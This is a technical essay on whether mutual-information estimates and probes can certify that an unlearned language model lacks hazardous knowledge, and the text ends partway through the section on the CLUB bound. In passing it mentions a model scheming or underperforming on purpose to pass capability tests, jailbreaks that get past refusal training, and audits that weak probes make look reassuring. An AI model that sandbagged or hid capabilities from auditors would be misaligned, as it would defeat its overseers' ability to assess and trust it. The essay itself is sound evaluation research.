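# Can estimated information bounds certify that a model lacks hazardous knowledge?

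## What a certificate of missing knowledge would have to prove

In AI safety, hazardous knowledge means information in a trained model that would help someone do serious harm, such as making a pathogen more dangerous or breaking into a power company's computers. Large language models learn it from their training text. Developers try to keep it from users by training models to refuse dangerous requests, by filtering the training text, or by unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove specific knowledge. Whoever approves the model's release needs to know whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to extract.

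Some developers and auditors try to show that a model lacks hazardous knowledge by measuring information. They may use a neural estimate of mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another) or a variational bound on it, found by optimising an approximating function. Often they use the loss of a probe, a small model that learns to predict an answer from the larger model's internal states. When the estimated information is near zero, they infer that the model knows nothing about the domain.

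To support the inference that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, an estimate has to work as a certificate: a statement that a quantity lies below a stated limit, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. This requires an upper bound on how much information is present, but most of the estimates in use are lower bounds, which establish only a minimum.

### Why anyone wants one

An open-weight release puts a model's parameters on the internet for anyone to copy and retrain. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can effectively take such a model offline afterwards, so arguing that it is safe requires more foresight than usual. Refusal training is a weak defence here, because prompts known as jailbreaks get around it and further training can remove it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb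 and Roger, 2024) gives this weakness as the reason to want unlearning, since jailbreaks cannot extract knowledge that is absent from the weights.

The same wish appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries have long used them. For AI, the simplest kind is the inability argument, which Goemans and colleagues phrase as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". In 2024 they observed that developers largely relied on such arguments, explicitly or implicitly, for AI systems at the time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument in which the developer lists capability red lines and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them.

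These arguments are weakest at a step that Goemans and colleagues call substitution. Nobody can directly observe that a system is bad at finding software vulnerabilities, so the developer replaces that claim with a testable one, that the system fails a particular set of vulnerability-finding tasks. The developer also adds a claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world, and all the doubt is then about this added claim.

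A review published in April 2026 examined how well test results support a claim about real use. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The evidence was the model's poor performance on tests of stealth and of situational awareness, its grasp of its own circumstances. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for flaws in the argument. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the claim that the model lacks such stealth in real use, which is the claim a deployment decision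 depends on.

One of the reviewers' counter-arguments is about the type of evidence, so it would apply to better tests too. The tests measure behaviour on specific tasks, while the claim is about "the absence of dangerous internal capabilities". A model might also underperform on purpose, and DeepMind offered no proof that Gemini had not. The reviewers cited experience in safety-critical industries and held that behavioural tests of a black box cannot on their own give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment requires. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they applied the stricter standard. Their objection also applies, with little change, to hazardous knowledge, because a model that fails every virology question may lack the knowledge or may just not be producing it.

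An information bound appears to avoid this problem because it concerns the model's internals and is a number, but the kind of evidence it provides depends on whether it is proved or estimated. A proved bound would be a good candidate for the formal certifications described in *Safety Cases* (2024), a catalogue of safety arguments. These are deductive arguments that a model has some formally specifiable safety property. A probe's measured loss would be empirical evidence, like any other test score, under the scheme in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which lists formal methods and empirical results as separate families of evidence. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical risk threshold in their template on similar grounds, writing that tying test results to one would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently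 not within reach".

### Entropy and mutual information

Write Y for the answer to a question. Its entropy is the average uncertainty about it before anyone has looked at the model:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Hazard benchmarks such as WMDP use multiple-choice questions with four answers. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, which is 1.386 nats or 2 bits. Someone who can rule out two of the four choices has 0.693 nats of uncertainty left.

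Now let Z be something an auditor can inspect, such as the vector of activations that the model computes for the question. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing Z, and the mutual information is the reduction:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Mutual information, I(Y;Z), is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Y and Z are independent. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it captures every kind of dependence. It also obeys the data processing inequality: no computation on Z can raise its mutual information with Y. The measure appeals to auditors because if I(Y;Z) is zero, no decoder of any size can use Z to predict Y better than guessing.

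### Three meanings of "no information"

In practice, "the model has no information about this" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

**Independence of the weights.** Deeb and Roger define removal by a counterfactual. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ);Y) must be 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, and Y is the true answer.

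An open-weight release calls for this claim because it covers everything anyone could do with the file. Deeb and Roger restrict it to facts that are practically impossible to guess, because a model with general knowledge can narrow down many answers it never read. Each fact also has only one value in the actual world, so sampling the distribution in the formula would require training many models on many invented histories. As an approximation, they attack the unlearned model and measure how accurately they can recover the facts. If accuracy is high, mutual information has to be high, but accuracy near chance means only that it is "probably low".

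**Independence of the representation.** This condition is I(Y;Z) = 0, where Z is the model's activations on a question drawn at random from a test set and Y is the answer. Probes try to estimate I(Y;Z), but it is a strange measure of knowledge. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that the representations of a sentence in BERT, an early language model from Google, contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one can in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the data processing inequality applies in both directions. The assumption is mild, though the proof ignores the finite precision of computer arithmetic.

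A hazard question's wording fixes the correct answer, so any representation from which the wording can be reconstructed carries the full 1.386 nats about the answer. This would be true even of a network with random weights, as long as it gave different questions different representations. The definition of mutual information allows an unlimited decoder, which could identify the question from the representation and supply the biology needed to answer it. A high value therefore need not mean that the model has any knowledge of the subject, and a true value near zero would mean that the representation had not preserved the question's wording.

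**No usable information.** The remedy is to limit the decoder. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a family V of permitted decoders, for example all linear probes, and define the uncertainty that remains for the best member of the family:

H_V(Y|Z) = the smallest average of −log f[Z](Y) over all f in V

H_V(Y|∅) is the same thing for decoders that receive no input. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

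I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

The definition also includes a technical condition, optional ignorance, which lets a decoder always disregard Z and output a fixed prediction. This keeps V-information from going negative. V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible decoder, and it is proportional to the R² of linear regression when V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian noise.

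V-information violates the data processing inequality by design, so processing data can increase the usable information in it. For example, an encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But it has almost no usable information for a reader who cannot decrypt it, and running the decryption program raises that amount. Neural networks do something similar when they turn raw pixels into features that a simple classifier can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form may likewise have high total information but low linearly usable information.

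An auditor who certifies that a linear probe can extract no information has therefore not ruled out that a decoder with one more layer could extract some, and the model's own later layers may be such a decoder.

If all three claims concern the same counterfactual Y, they are ordered from strongest to weakest. If the weights are independent of a fact, so are the activations, at least on inputs that do not reveal the fact, and then no decoder can extract it. The reverse implications do not hold. Probes can find nothing in an unlearned model even though a jailbreak still elicits the knowledge. Even independence of the weights does not establish how fast the model would relearn the material.

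### What can be guaranteed about usable information

V-information does have one thing that mutual information in general lacks, a finite-sample guarantee in both directions. Suppose the log-probabilities that decoders in V assign all lie between −B and B, and the auditor has N sampled questions. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true V-information by at most

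4R + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N)

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, a measure of how well its members can fit pure noise. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Because the guarantee is two-sided, it includes an upper bound, and so a real certificate about V is possible.

If four-choice probes never assign any answer a probability below 1%, B is about 4.6. At 95% confidence with 1,000 questions, the second term alone is then 0.79 nats, more than half of the 1.386-nat maximum. Reducing that term to 0.07 nats (0.1 bit) takes about 130,000 questions, before counting R. Sharper inequalities would lower that number, but a benchmark of a few hundred items would probably still be far too small. The theorem also concerns the decoder in V that performs best on the sample. A standard optimiser will find it for linear probes, but nobody can be sure of finding it for deep networks. If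 the search fails, the estimate will be too low, and a model could be certified as lacking knowledge it has.

The choice of baseline matters as well as the choice of V, because some answers can be guessed from the wording of a question or from harmless textbook biology. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper about interpreting probe scores, describes a method that Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021. The method uses one probe on a baseline B and another on B together with a deeper layer, and counts only the difference between their scores as information the layer adds. The paper itself proposes a floor, which is what a declared set of background information already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input would support. A hazard audit needs at least the floor, because otherwise it will count ordinary biology knowledge as dangerous.

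### What a probe's loss proves

The link between probes and mutual information is an old one. Let q be any decoder and let its loss be the cross-entropy, the average of −log q(Y|Z). Write p(Y|Z) for the true probabilities of the answers given the representation. Adding and subtracting log p(Y|Z) inside the average splits the loss into two parts:

loss(q) = H(Y|Z) + average KL(p ‖ q)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when they match. So no decoder can have an expected loss below H(Y|Z), and the ideal decoder attains it. Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives

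I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − (the lowest loss any decoder can achieve)

The word "any" in this identity covers every function there is. An actual audit has one probe, or perhaps fifty. Its loss is at or above the minimum, so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a figure at or below the mutual information:

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − loss(q)

This is the variational lower bound from Barber and Agakov's *The IM Algorithm* (2003). It equals the true information when q matches the true probabilities. A lower bound suited their goal of designing encoders that send as much information as possible through a noisy channel, because raising the bound guarantees that at least that much information gets through. An auditor of hazardous knowledge wants the information to be small, and a falling lower bound puts no upper limit on it.

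In the earlier four-choice question, H(Y) = 1.386 nats. If a probe has a true expected loss of 1.35 nats, the representation carries at least 1.386 − 1.35 = 0.036 nats about the answer. The KL term could be anything from zero to 1.35, so the representation could carry only that much, or it could carry all 1.386 nats, with the rest in a form this probe cannot use. A better probe with a loss of 1.20 would raise the lower bound to 0.186 nats, and the earlier bound would still be correct. A probe that does no better than chance, with a loss of 1.386 or above, gives a lower bound of zero, which adds nothing because mutual information is never negative.

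The example relies on the true expected loss. A loss measured on a finite test set has sampling error, so a measured 1.35 on a few hundred questions may not establish even the 0.036. A loss on the probe's own training questions establishes nothing, because the probe can memorise them.

Pimentel and colleagues' results show how much a good probe can miss. They measured how much BERT's representations reveal about a word's part of speech in eleven languages, and compared them with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. On their assumptions, one can compute the fastText vector from the BERT representation, so BERT must carry at least as much information. For each estimate they trained 50 probes and kept the one that did best on validation data, yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about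 part of speech was 0.36 bits with the BERT probe and 0.23 bits with the fastText probe. The true figure for BERT cannot exceed the fastText one, so the best of 50 probes missed at least 0.13 bits, give or take sampling error, even though no one had trained BERT to hide information from a probe.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers estimating mutual information should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex, because a lower loss gives a tighter bound. This is good advice for finding information, but in an audit for hazardous knowledge, a weaker probe makes the model look safer, so an auditor can get a more reassuring result by putting less effort into the probe.

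### What an upper bound would buy

Suppose that an auditor did have a proved upper limit on I(Y;Z). Turning it into a limit on what a user could get out of the model takes Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe as the oldest tool of its kind and still arguably the most versatile. Let e be the probability that a guess at the answer is wrong, with M possible answers. Then

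H(Y | guess) ≤ h(e) + e log(M − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. To settle what the answer is, given the guess, one can first ask whether the guess is right, which costs h(e). Only when it is wrong, a fraction e of the time, does one also have to ask which of the other M − 1 answers is correct. By the data processing inequality, a guess made from Z has no more information about Y than Z has, so the limit applies to every decoder at once.

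For four equally likely answers H(Y) is 2 bits. If the proved limit is 0.1 bit per question, at least 1.9 bits of uncertainty remain after any guess, and so h(e) + e log₂3 must be at least 1.9. Solving for e gives an error rate of at least 58%. Accuracy can therefore reach about 42%, against 25% by chance. The figure is not an artefact of a loose inequality. A source that points to the right answer 42% of the time, and spreads its errors evenly over the other three, carries just about 0.1 bit. (The better-known short form of Fano's inequality is looser and would permit 55% here. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the full form when there are only two answers, and with four it still pays.)

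So a limit as small as 0.1 bit allows an advantage of 17 percentage points over chance. A limit of 0.01 bit allows an accuracy of about 30%, and 0.001 bit allows about 27%. For small amounts of information, the advantage is roughly proportional to the square root of the limit, so reducing the limit a hundredfold reduces the advantage only tenfold. To show that accuracy is within two points of chance, an auditor has to prove a limit near 0.001 bit, but the sampling errors above are already much larger than 0.1 bit.

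The limit is also an average over questions, and Fano's inequality does not constrain how the information is distributed across them. Complete knowledge of one four-choice answer is worth 2 bits, so a decoder could extract an average of 0.1 bit per question by getting one answer in twenty with certainty and learning nothing about the other nineteen. Its overall accuracy would be about 29%, which looks much safer than the 42% limit. But on a bank of 1,000 questions, the decoder would still extract fifty answers. If those were the answers a weapons project was missing, the low average would give little assurance of safety.

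## MINE, a neural estimator, and the theorem that limits it

Using Fano's inequality requires a value for the mutual information I(Y;Z), and one popular way to estimate it is to train a neural network. *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), which works this way. Older methods, which sort the data into bins or measure distances between neighbouring points, usually scale badly to long vectors such as a language model's activations. MINE can handle much longer vectors. The quantity it maximises is a lower bound on I(Y;Z), as is H(Y) minus a probe's loss.

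### Real pairs and shuffled pairs

MINE starts from another way of writing mutual information. Let p(y,z) be the probability that answer y and representation z occur together, and p(y)p(z) the probability they would have if they were independent. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the two:

I(Y;Z) = KL( p(y,z) ‖ p(y)p(z) )

An auditor can sample from both distributions. Pairing each question's representation with its correct answer gives draws from the first. Shuffling the answers at random among the questions gives draws from the second. If Z contains no information about Y, real pairs can't be distinguished from shuffled ones. The more information Z contains about Y, the easier they are to tell apart.

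The Donsker–Varadhan bound, a result from probability theory that is decades older than MINE, turns this into something a computer can optimise. For any function T that gives each pair a score,

I(Y;Z) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

The inequality holds because the gap between its two sides is KL(p(y,z) ‖ g), which is never negative. Here g is the probability distribution obtained by weighting each shuffled pair by e^T and normalizing. The gap is zero when the score T equals log[p(y,z) / p(y)p(z)] plus any constant, so the ideal score compares how often a pair actually occurs with how often it would occur by chance.

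In MINE, T is a neural network called the critic. At each training step, the program draws a batch of real pairs and a batch of shuffled pairs, calculates the right-hand side, and adjusts the network to raise that value. The highest value the network reaches is the estimate. Small batches bias the adjustments because the formula takes the log of an average. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by keeping a moving average of the second term.

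Suppose a representation completely reveals a four-choice answer, so the true information is 1.386 nats. The critic scores a pair t if the answer matches the representation and 0 otherwise. All the real pairs match, as do a quarter of the shuffled ones, so the bound is t − log((e^t + 3)/4). With the same representation, improving the critic raises the bound from 0.64 nats at t = 1 to 1.05 at t = 2 and 1.37 at t = 5.

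The bound is zero at t = 0, and also for any critic that gives every pair the same score c, because c − log(e^c) = 0. This holds whatever the true mutual information is. A network can end up constant, or nearly so, because there is no information to find, but also because it is too small, its learning rate is bad or its training stopped too early. You can't tell these cases apart from a near-zero estimate alone, which matters because auditors of unlearned models have used neural estimates of this kind.

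A finite sample can also push the estimate too high. Like a probe, a critic can memorise its training data. If it scores each real pair M and everything else 0, the estimate is M, for any M the network can output. Evaluating the critic on fresh pairs removes this problem but leaves sampling error. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality holds for true averages, and MINE uses sample averages, so a measured MINE value is not strictly a lower bound either.

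### An error in the sample-size proof

Belghazi and colleagues proved that MINE is consistent, meaning that with a suitable network and unlimited data it converges to the true mutual information. They also stated a theorem about finite data. If the critic has d parameters and its scores lie between −M and M, then under the theorem the number of samples sufficient for accuracy ε grows roughly as d log d / ε², and only polynomially with M. Even as stated, the theorem would have given auditors an error bar only around the value that the best critic in the chosen family could reach. It assumed that this value was close to the true mutual information.

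The theorem is wrong, as McAllester and Stratos (2020) showed in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average when the values lie in a known range. Belghazi and colleagues derived the limit for T, whose size is at most M, but then applied it to e^T, which can be as large as e^M. With the correct range, the required sample size grows exponentially with M. Measuring a lot of information requires a large M, because the estimate cannot exceed 2M nats when the critic's scores lie between −M and M.

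The average of e^T over shuffled pairs is hard to estimate because very rare pairs can dominate it. For example, a critic might score almost every shuffled pair 0 but give a score of 20 to one in a hundred million. Since e^20 is about 485 million, those rare pairs raise the true average from 1 to about 5.9, and its log from 0 to about 1.8. A sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs will almost certainly contain none of them, so the auditor would subtract 0 instead of about 1.8 and report a value about 1.8 nats too high.

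### Why no valid lower bound can be large

McAllester and Stratos prove that no formula can avoid the exponential if the bound is distribution-free (valid for every possible data distribution) and holds with high confidence.

Their Theorem 3.1 concerns KL(p ‖ q) for two distributions p and q. It is generous to the auditor, who knows p exactly and only has to learn about q from N samples. Let B be any rule that turns this material into a number, and suppose that, whatever p and q are, B is at or below the true divergence with probability at least 1 − δ. Now mix a small share of p into q:

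q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p

The mixture q̃ gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that p gives it, so the ratio p/q̃ never exceeds N. KL(p ‖ q̃), the average log of that ratio, is therefore at most ln N. Since B is valid for every distribution, including q̃, it exceeds ln N on samples from q̃ with probability at most δ.

But the auditor often cannot tell q̃ from q. Each draw from the mixture comes from p with probability only 1/N, so all N draws come from q with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. This is at least 1/4 for any N of two or more, and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as N grows. A sample drawn entirely from q in this way has the same distribution as a real sample from q. If δ is 1%, B exceeds ln N on at most 1% of samples from the mixture. Even if all of these failures fall among the pure-q samples, which make up at least a quarter of the total, B exceeds ln N on at most 4% of the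 pure-q samples. So on real samples from q, B is at most ln N with probability at least 96%, however large the true divergence is.

For mutual information, p is the distribution of real pairs and q is the distribution of shuffled pairs. It is odd to assume that the auditor knows p exactly, but Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, state the same ln N limit for the case where both distributions are known only through samples. McAllester and Stratos derive a more natural version using entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a valid lower bound on mutual information is also a valid lower bound on entropy. They take a distribution with huge entropy, keep its most likely outcomes, and replace the long tail with a finite number of equally likely outcomes, a fixed multiple of N². As in the birthday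 problem, N draws from either distribution will rarely hit the same tail outcome twice, so the pattern of repeats does not reveal which distribution produced the sample. The replacement has entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant.

The result is their Theorem 1.1. If B is a distribution-free lower bound on mutual information with 99% confidence, then on any distribution, given at least 50 samples, with probability at least 96%,

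B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

With N = 10,000 samples, this is 2 × 9.21 + 5, or about 23 nats (34 bits). A million samples raise it only to about 33 nats. Certifying that at least 100 nats are present would take around 4 × 10^20 samples.

### What the theorem means for a certificate

The theorem is sometimes relevant to hazardous knowledge, but not for the multiple-choice questions that most audits use. A four-choice answer carries at most 1.386 nats, and ln N already exceeds that with five samples, so the theorem does not prevent a good lower bound for such questions. If an estimator gives 0.02 nats on a multiple-choice benchmark, an auditor cannot attribute the low figure to this limit. Either there is little information, the critic is poor, or the sample was unlucky.

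The theorem also does not supply the upper bound that a certificate needs. It limits what a valid method can report from 10,000 samples to 23 nats, but the true value could be 5 nats or 5,000, so the limit does not prove that a representation holds at most 23 nats. A useful upper bound that is valid for all data is impossible for separate reasons.

The limit does matter for free text. McAllester and Stratos estimated that two news articles about related events share about 120 bits, and that an English sentence and its German translation share about 55. Confirming the 120 bits (83 nats) with a distribution-free lower bound would require roughly 10^17 samples. So if an auditor measured the dependence between a model's activations and whole passages of a forget set (the text that unlearning is meant to remove), any valid lower bound might be far below the true value, which would make the model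 look safer than it is.

The only way around the theorem is to assume something about the distribution. A lower bound that is valid only for Gaussian data, for example, can be large, but a certificate based on it is only as reliable as the assumption that the data are Gaussian.

### Estimating two entropies instead

McAllester and Stratos also propose a difference-of-entropies estimator, which does not bound mutual information. Since mutual information is H(X) − H(X|Y), they fit one model that predicts X alone and another that predicts X from Y, then subtract the second loss from the first. Each loss is an upper bound on its entropy, and its sampling error shrinks as 1/√N even when the entropy is large. But the estimate is too high if the first loss overestimates its entropy by more than the second does, and too low if it overestimates by less.

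The researchers tested the new estimator on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, whose true information has an exact formula. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 samples. At a true value of 18.4 nats, the new estimator gave 18.4 and MINE gave 9.4. At 106.3 nats, the new estimator gave 104.2 and MINE gave 34.6. The conditions favoured every method because the researchers chose the settings that brought each estimate closest to the known answer, which no auditor can do. The new estimator's internal models also either matched the data exactly (Gaussian) or came close (logistic).

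The estimator gave −2.4 bits on shuffled news articles and −2.6 bits on shuffled translations, where the true mutual information is zero. These errors are small relative to 120 bits, but they are larger than the 2 bits in a complete answer to a four-choice question.

With multiple-choice questions, the auditor already knows H(Y) and has only one loss to estimate, so the method reduces to H(Y) minus a probe's loss, which is the Barber–Agakov lower bound again. To get an upper bound on information, the auditor would need a lower bound on H(Y|Z), that is, a proof that no decoder's loss could fall below some value. McAllester and Stratos write that lower bounds on entropy amount to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", since a much stronger model might always find structure that existing ones miss.

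### InfoNCE and its cap

Another common estimator, InfoNCE, avoids the unstable exponential average by setting the critic a multiple-choice test. Van den Oord and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a way to train representations, and other researchers then took it up for measuring information. The critic sees one answer and K representations. One belongs to that answer's question, and the other K − 1 are random draws. The critic gives each a positive score r, and the estimate is the average of

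log [ r(true partner) / mean of all K scores ]

The mean includes the true partner's own score, so it is at least 1/K of that score. The fraction therefore cannot exceed K, and the estimate cannot exceed log K. With 64 candidates, the cap is 6 bits, or 4.16 nats. McAllester and Stratos ran a Gaussian test with batches of 128, where the cap was 4.85 nats. InfoNCE gave 4.82 nats when the true value was 18.4 and 4.85 when it was 106.3.

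*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) points out that InfoNCE is inaccurate even when the true mutual information is below the cap. Even with a perfect critic, InfoNCE approaches a different divergence, which is below the mutual information for every finite K. When the true value is 2 bits, the paper's formula puts the highest estimate InfoNCE can give at 1.19 bits for K = 4 and 1.93 bits for K = 64.

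A representation that fully reveals a four-choice answer carries two bits, and the InfoNCE estimate for this case is easy to calculate exactly. About a quarter of the random candidates have the same answer as the true partner, so a perfect critic must give them the same score as the true partner. The estimate is then log K minus the average log of the number of tied candidates, which comes to 1.32 bits for K = 4 and 1.97 bits for K = 64. These values are slightly above Ryu and colleagues' figures, so their formula is not a strict limit in every case. Still, with four candidates, the estimate is only about two-thirds of the true information, even with a perfect critic.

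Their remedy, InfoNCE-anchor, adds trials in which none of the K candidates is a true partner, and the critic must also identify these trials. This fixes the absolute scale of its scores, which ordinary InfoNCE leaves undetermined. The estimate is then the average of the log scores over real pairs, which is not capped at log K. They tested it on Gaussian data, handwritten digits and BERT's representations of film reviews, with true values from 2 to 10 bits and batches of 64. It tracked the true values more closely than the other estimators on all three. This is partly because it is no longer a lower bound, so if the critic's scores are wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low.

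### Bias and variance

An estimator can fail by being wrong on average (bias) or by giving very different estimates on different samples (variance). *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) classifies the main lower bounds by their variance and by whether they depend on the batch size. InfoNCE has low variance and high bias. MINE has less bias but can have very high variance. The same is true of NWJ, a closely related bound named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, which replaces the log of the average with a simpler and looser term.

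MINE estimates are less stable when they are larger. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) shows that, for large n, the variance of the second term in MINE is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the estimated information in nats and n is the number of shuffled samples. With 10,000 samples, the standard deviation is at least about 1.5 nats at an estimate of 10 nats, but under 0.02 nats at 1.386 nats. This problem, like the ln N limit, therefore mostly does not affect multiple-choice questions. The SMILE estimator clips extreme scores in the second term, which reduces the variance but adds bias.

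*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019), which proposed SMILE, also tested whether estimates are zero for independent data, do not rise when the data is processed, and add up across independent parts. No method passed all these tests. Estimators that model the data's distribution did badly when the information was small, failing on independence and data processing, while those that train a critic to tell pairs apart did badly when it was large, failing on additivity. A hazard audit looks for small amounts of information, so it would have to rely on critics, but a critic that has learned nothing also passes the independence test perfectly.

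The direction of the error can vary even for a given method. *NMINE* (2026) describes a neural estimator of normalised mutual information and compares it, on Gaussian data with up to eight dimensions, with KSG, a widely used method based on nearest-neighbour distances. As the dimension rose, the neural estimate fell further below the true value and the KSG estimate rose further above it.

### Recent benchmarks

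Most of these tests used Gaussian data or large samples. *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) tested harder conditions, using 2,340 synthetic datasets with 10 to 500 samples, 2 to 32 dimensions, and true information values from 0 to 40. MINE did far worse than KSG, a method from 2004. KSG's mean squared error was 27 to 43, depending on the sample size and the families of distributions, or a typical error of more than 5. MINE's was 6,300 to 120,000. A minority of extreme estimates probably accounts for most of that error, since the spread was several times larger than the average. KSG was stable, but its estimates were too low at all medium and high dimensions and levelled off as the true information increased.

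Gritsai and colleagues' own estimator, MIST, is a network trained on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information. It takes in a whole dataset and outputs an estimate. With more than 300 samples, its mean squared error was 0.28 on families of distributions it had seen in training and 8.8 on new ones, against 27 and 43 for KSG. This is a large improvement, but nothing guarantees that it carries over to a language model's activations. MIST also produces uncertainty intervals, which a certificate would need, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only around 80% of the time, and Gritsai and colleagues warn that they can degrade on data unlike the training set.

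The closest of these tests to an audit is in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025). Chen, Ou and colleagues took 4,000 pairs of film reviews, computed each review's representation with Llama-3 or BERT, and compressed it to 16 numbers. They could calculate the true mutual information accurately from how they had built the pairs. They ran a similar test on 10,000 pairs of small synthetic images. Their estimator first transforms each variable separately to a standard distribution, then fits a fairly simple model to the remaining dependence, so it has less to learn from limited data.

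| Data | True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Chen and colleagues' estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, blurred spots | 1 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Images, blurred spots | 7 | 5.46 | 3.83 | 6.53 |
| Images, rectangles | 7 | 5.39 | 3.86 | 5.02 |
| Llama-3, reviews | about 2.1 | 1.83 | 1.64 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3, reviews | about 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| BERT, reviews | about 1.5 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
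| BERT, reviews | about 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Every figure in the table is below the truth, including those of the new estimator, which was also less accurate than MINE on the rectangles and on one of the BERT tests. On the reviews the shortfalls are moderate, mostly between 5% and 25%, which is encouraging for rough measurement. But the pairs differed only in whether the reviews were positive or negative, which language models represent very clearly and which no one had trained these models to hide. An auditor also cannot just add 25% to be safe, because another estimator in the same comparison, MRE, gave 1.23 where the truth was 0.9.

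*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, July 2026) made a broader comparison of nearest-neighbour methods, critics such as MINE, and newer estimators based on diffusion models, the technology behind image generators. No method was best in every test. Nearest-neighbour methods did best on low-dimensional data, while diffusion estimators did best when there was a lot of information to measure. On 64-dimensional Gaussian data with 128 nats of mutual information, one diffusion estimator recovered about 100. It recovered about 50 when the researchers changed the shape of each variable's distribution but left the dependence between variables unchanged. With few samples, the diffusion estimators tended to overestimate.

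For small amounts of information, how the data was presented mattered most. Foresti and colleagues paired handwritten digits so that the two images shared a known amount of information about which digit they showed. On the raw pixels, when the true value was 0.5 nats, MINE was off by 0.24 nats and NWJ by 0.41. On photographs that another network had first compressed to 16 numbers each, both were within 0.03 nats of the true value at every level up to 2.3 nats. The critics could in principle have learned a similar compression, but they did not. An auditor working with thousands of raw activations is closer to the raw-pixel case, and one who compresses them first has to show that the compression did not discard the hazardous knowledge.

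They also found that estimators perform poorly when rare events make the dependence very uneven. They tested a channel that usually sends the same uninformative symbol and occasionally sends an informative one. The estimators tended not to learn the rare part, so their estimates were biased. A model that has kept a few dangerous answers and lost the rest might produce a similar pattern.

In the test on compressed photographs, one nearest-neighbour method, WKL, had an error of 0.00 when the true information was zero, 0.50 when it was 0.5, and so on up to 2.3. WKL would produce this pattern if it returned zero every time. An auditor who checked it only on data where the true information was zero would have found no error.

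## CLUB, an upper bound that fails when its model is learned

A certificate needs an estimate that stays above the true information, and a widely used candidate is the Contrastive Log-ratio Upper Bound (CLUB). In *CLUB*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) designed it for training networks rather than auditing them, so that the learned representations carry little information about an unwanted attribute. Minimising a lower bound such as MINE does not ensure this.

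### The formula with the true conditional

CLUB uses the same real and shuffled pairs as MINE. With p(y|z) again the true probability of answer y given representation z (the conditional distribution), its formula is

I_CLUB = (average of log p(Y|Z) over real pairs) − (average of log p(Y|Z) over shuffled pairs)

Mutual information has almost the same form:

I(Y;Z) = (average of log p(Y|Z) over real pairs) − (average of log p(Y))

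CLUB and the mutual information differ only in the term subtracted. The overall probability p(y) is the average of p(y|z) over all representations, and by Jensen's inequality the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. CLUB subtracts the average of the logs, so it is never below the mutual information. The two are equal only when Y and Z are independent.

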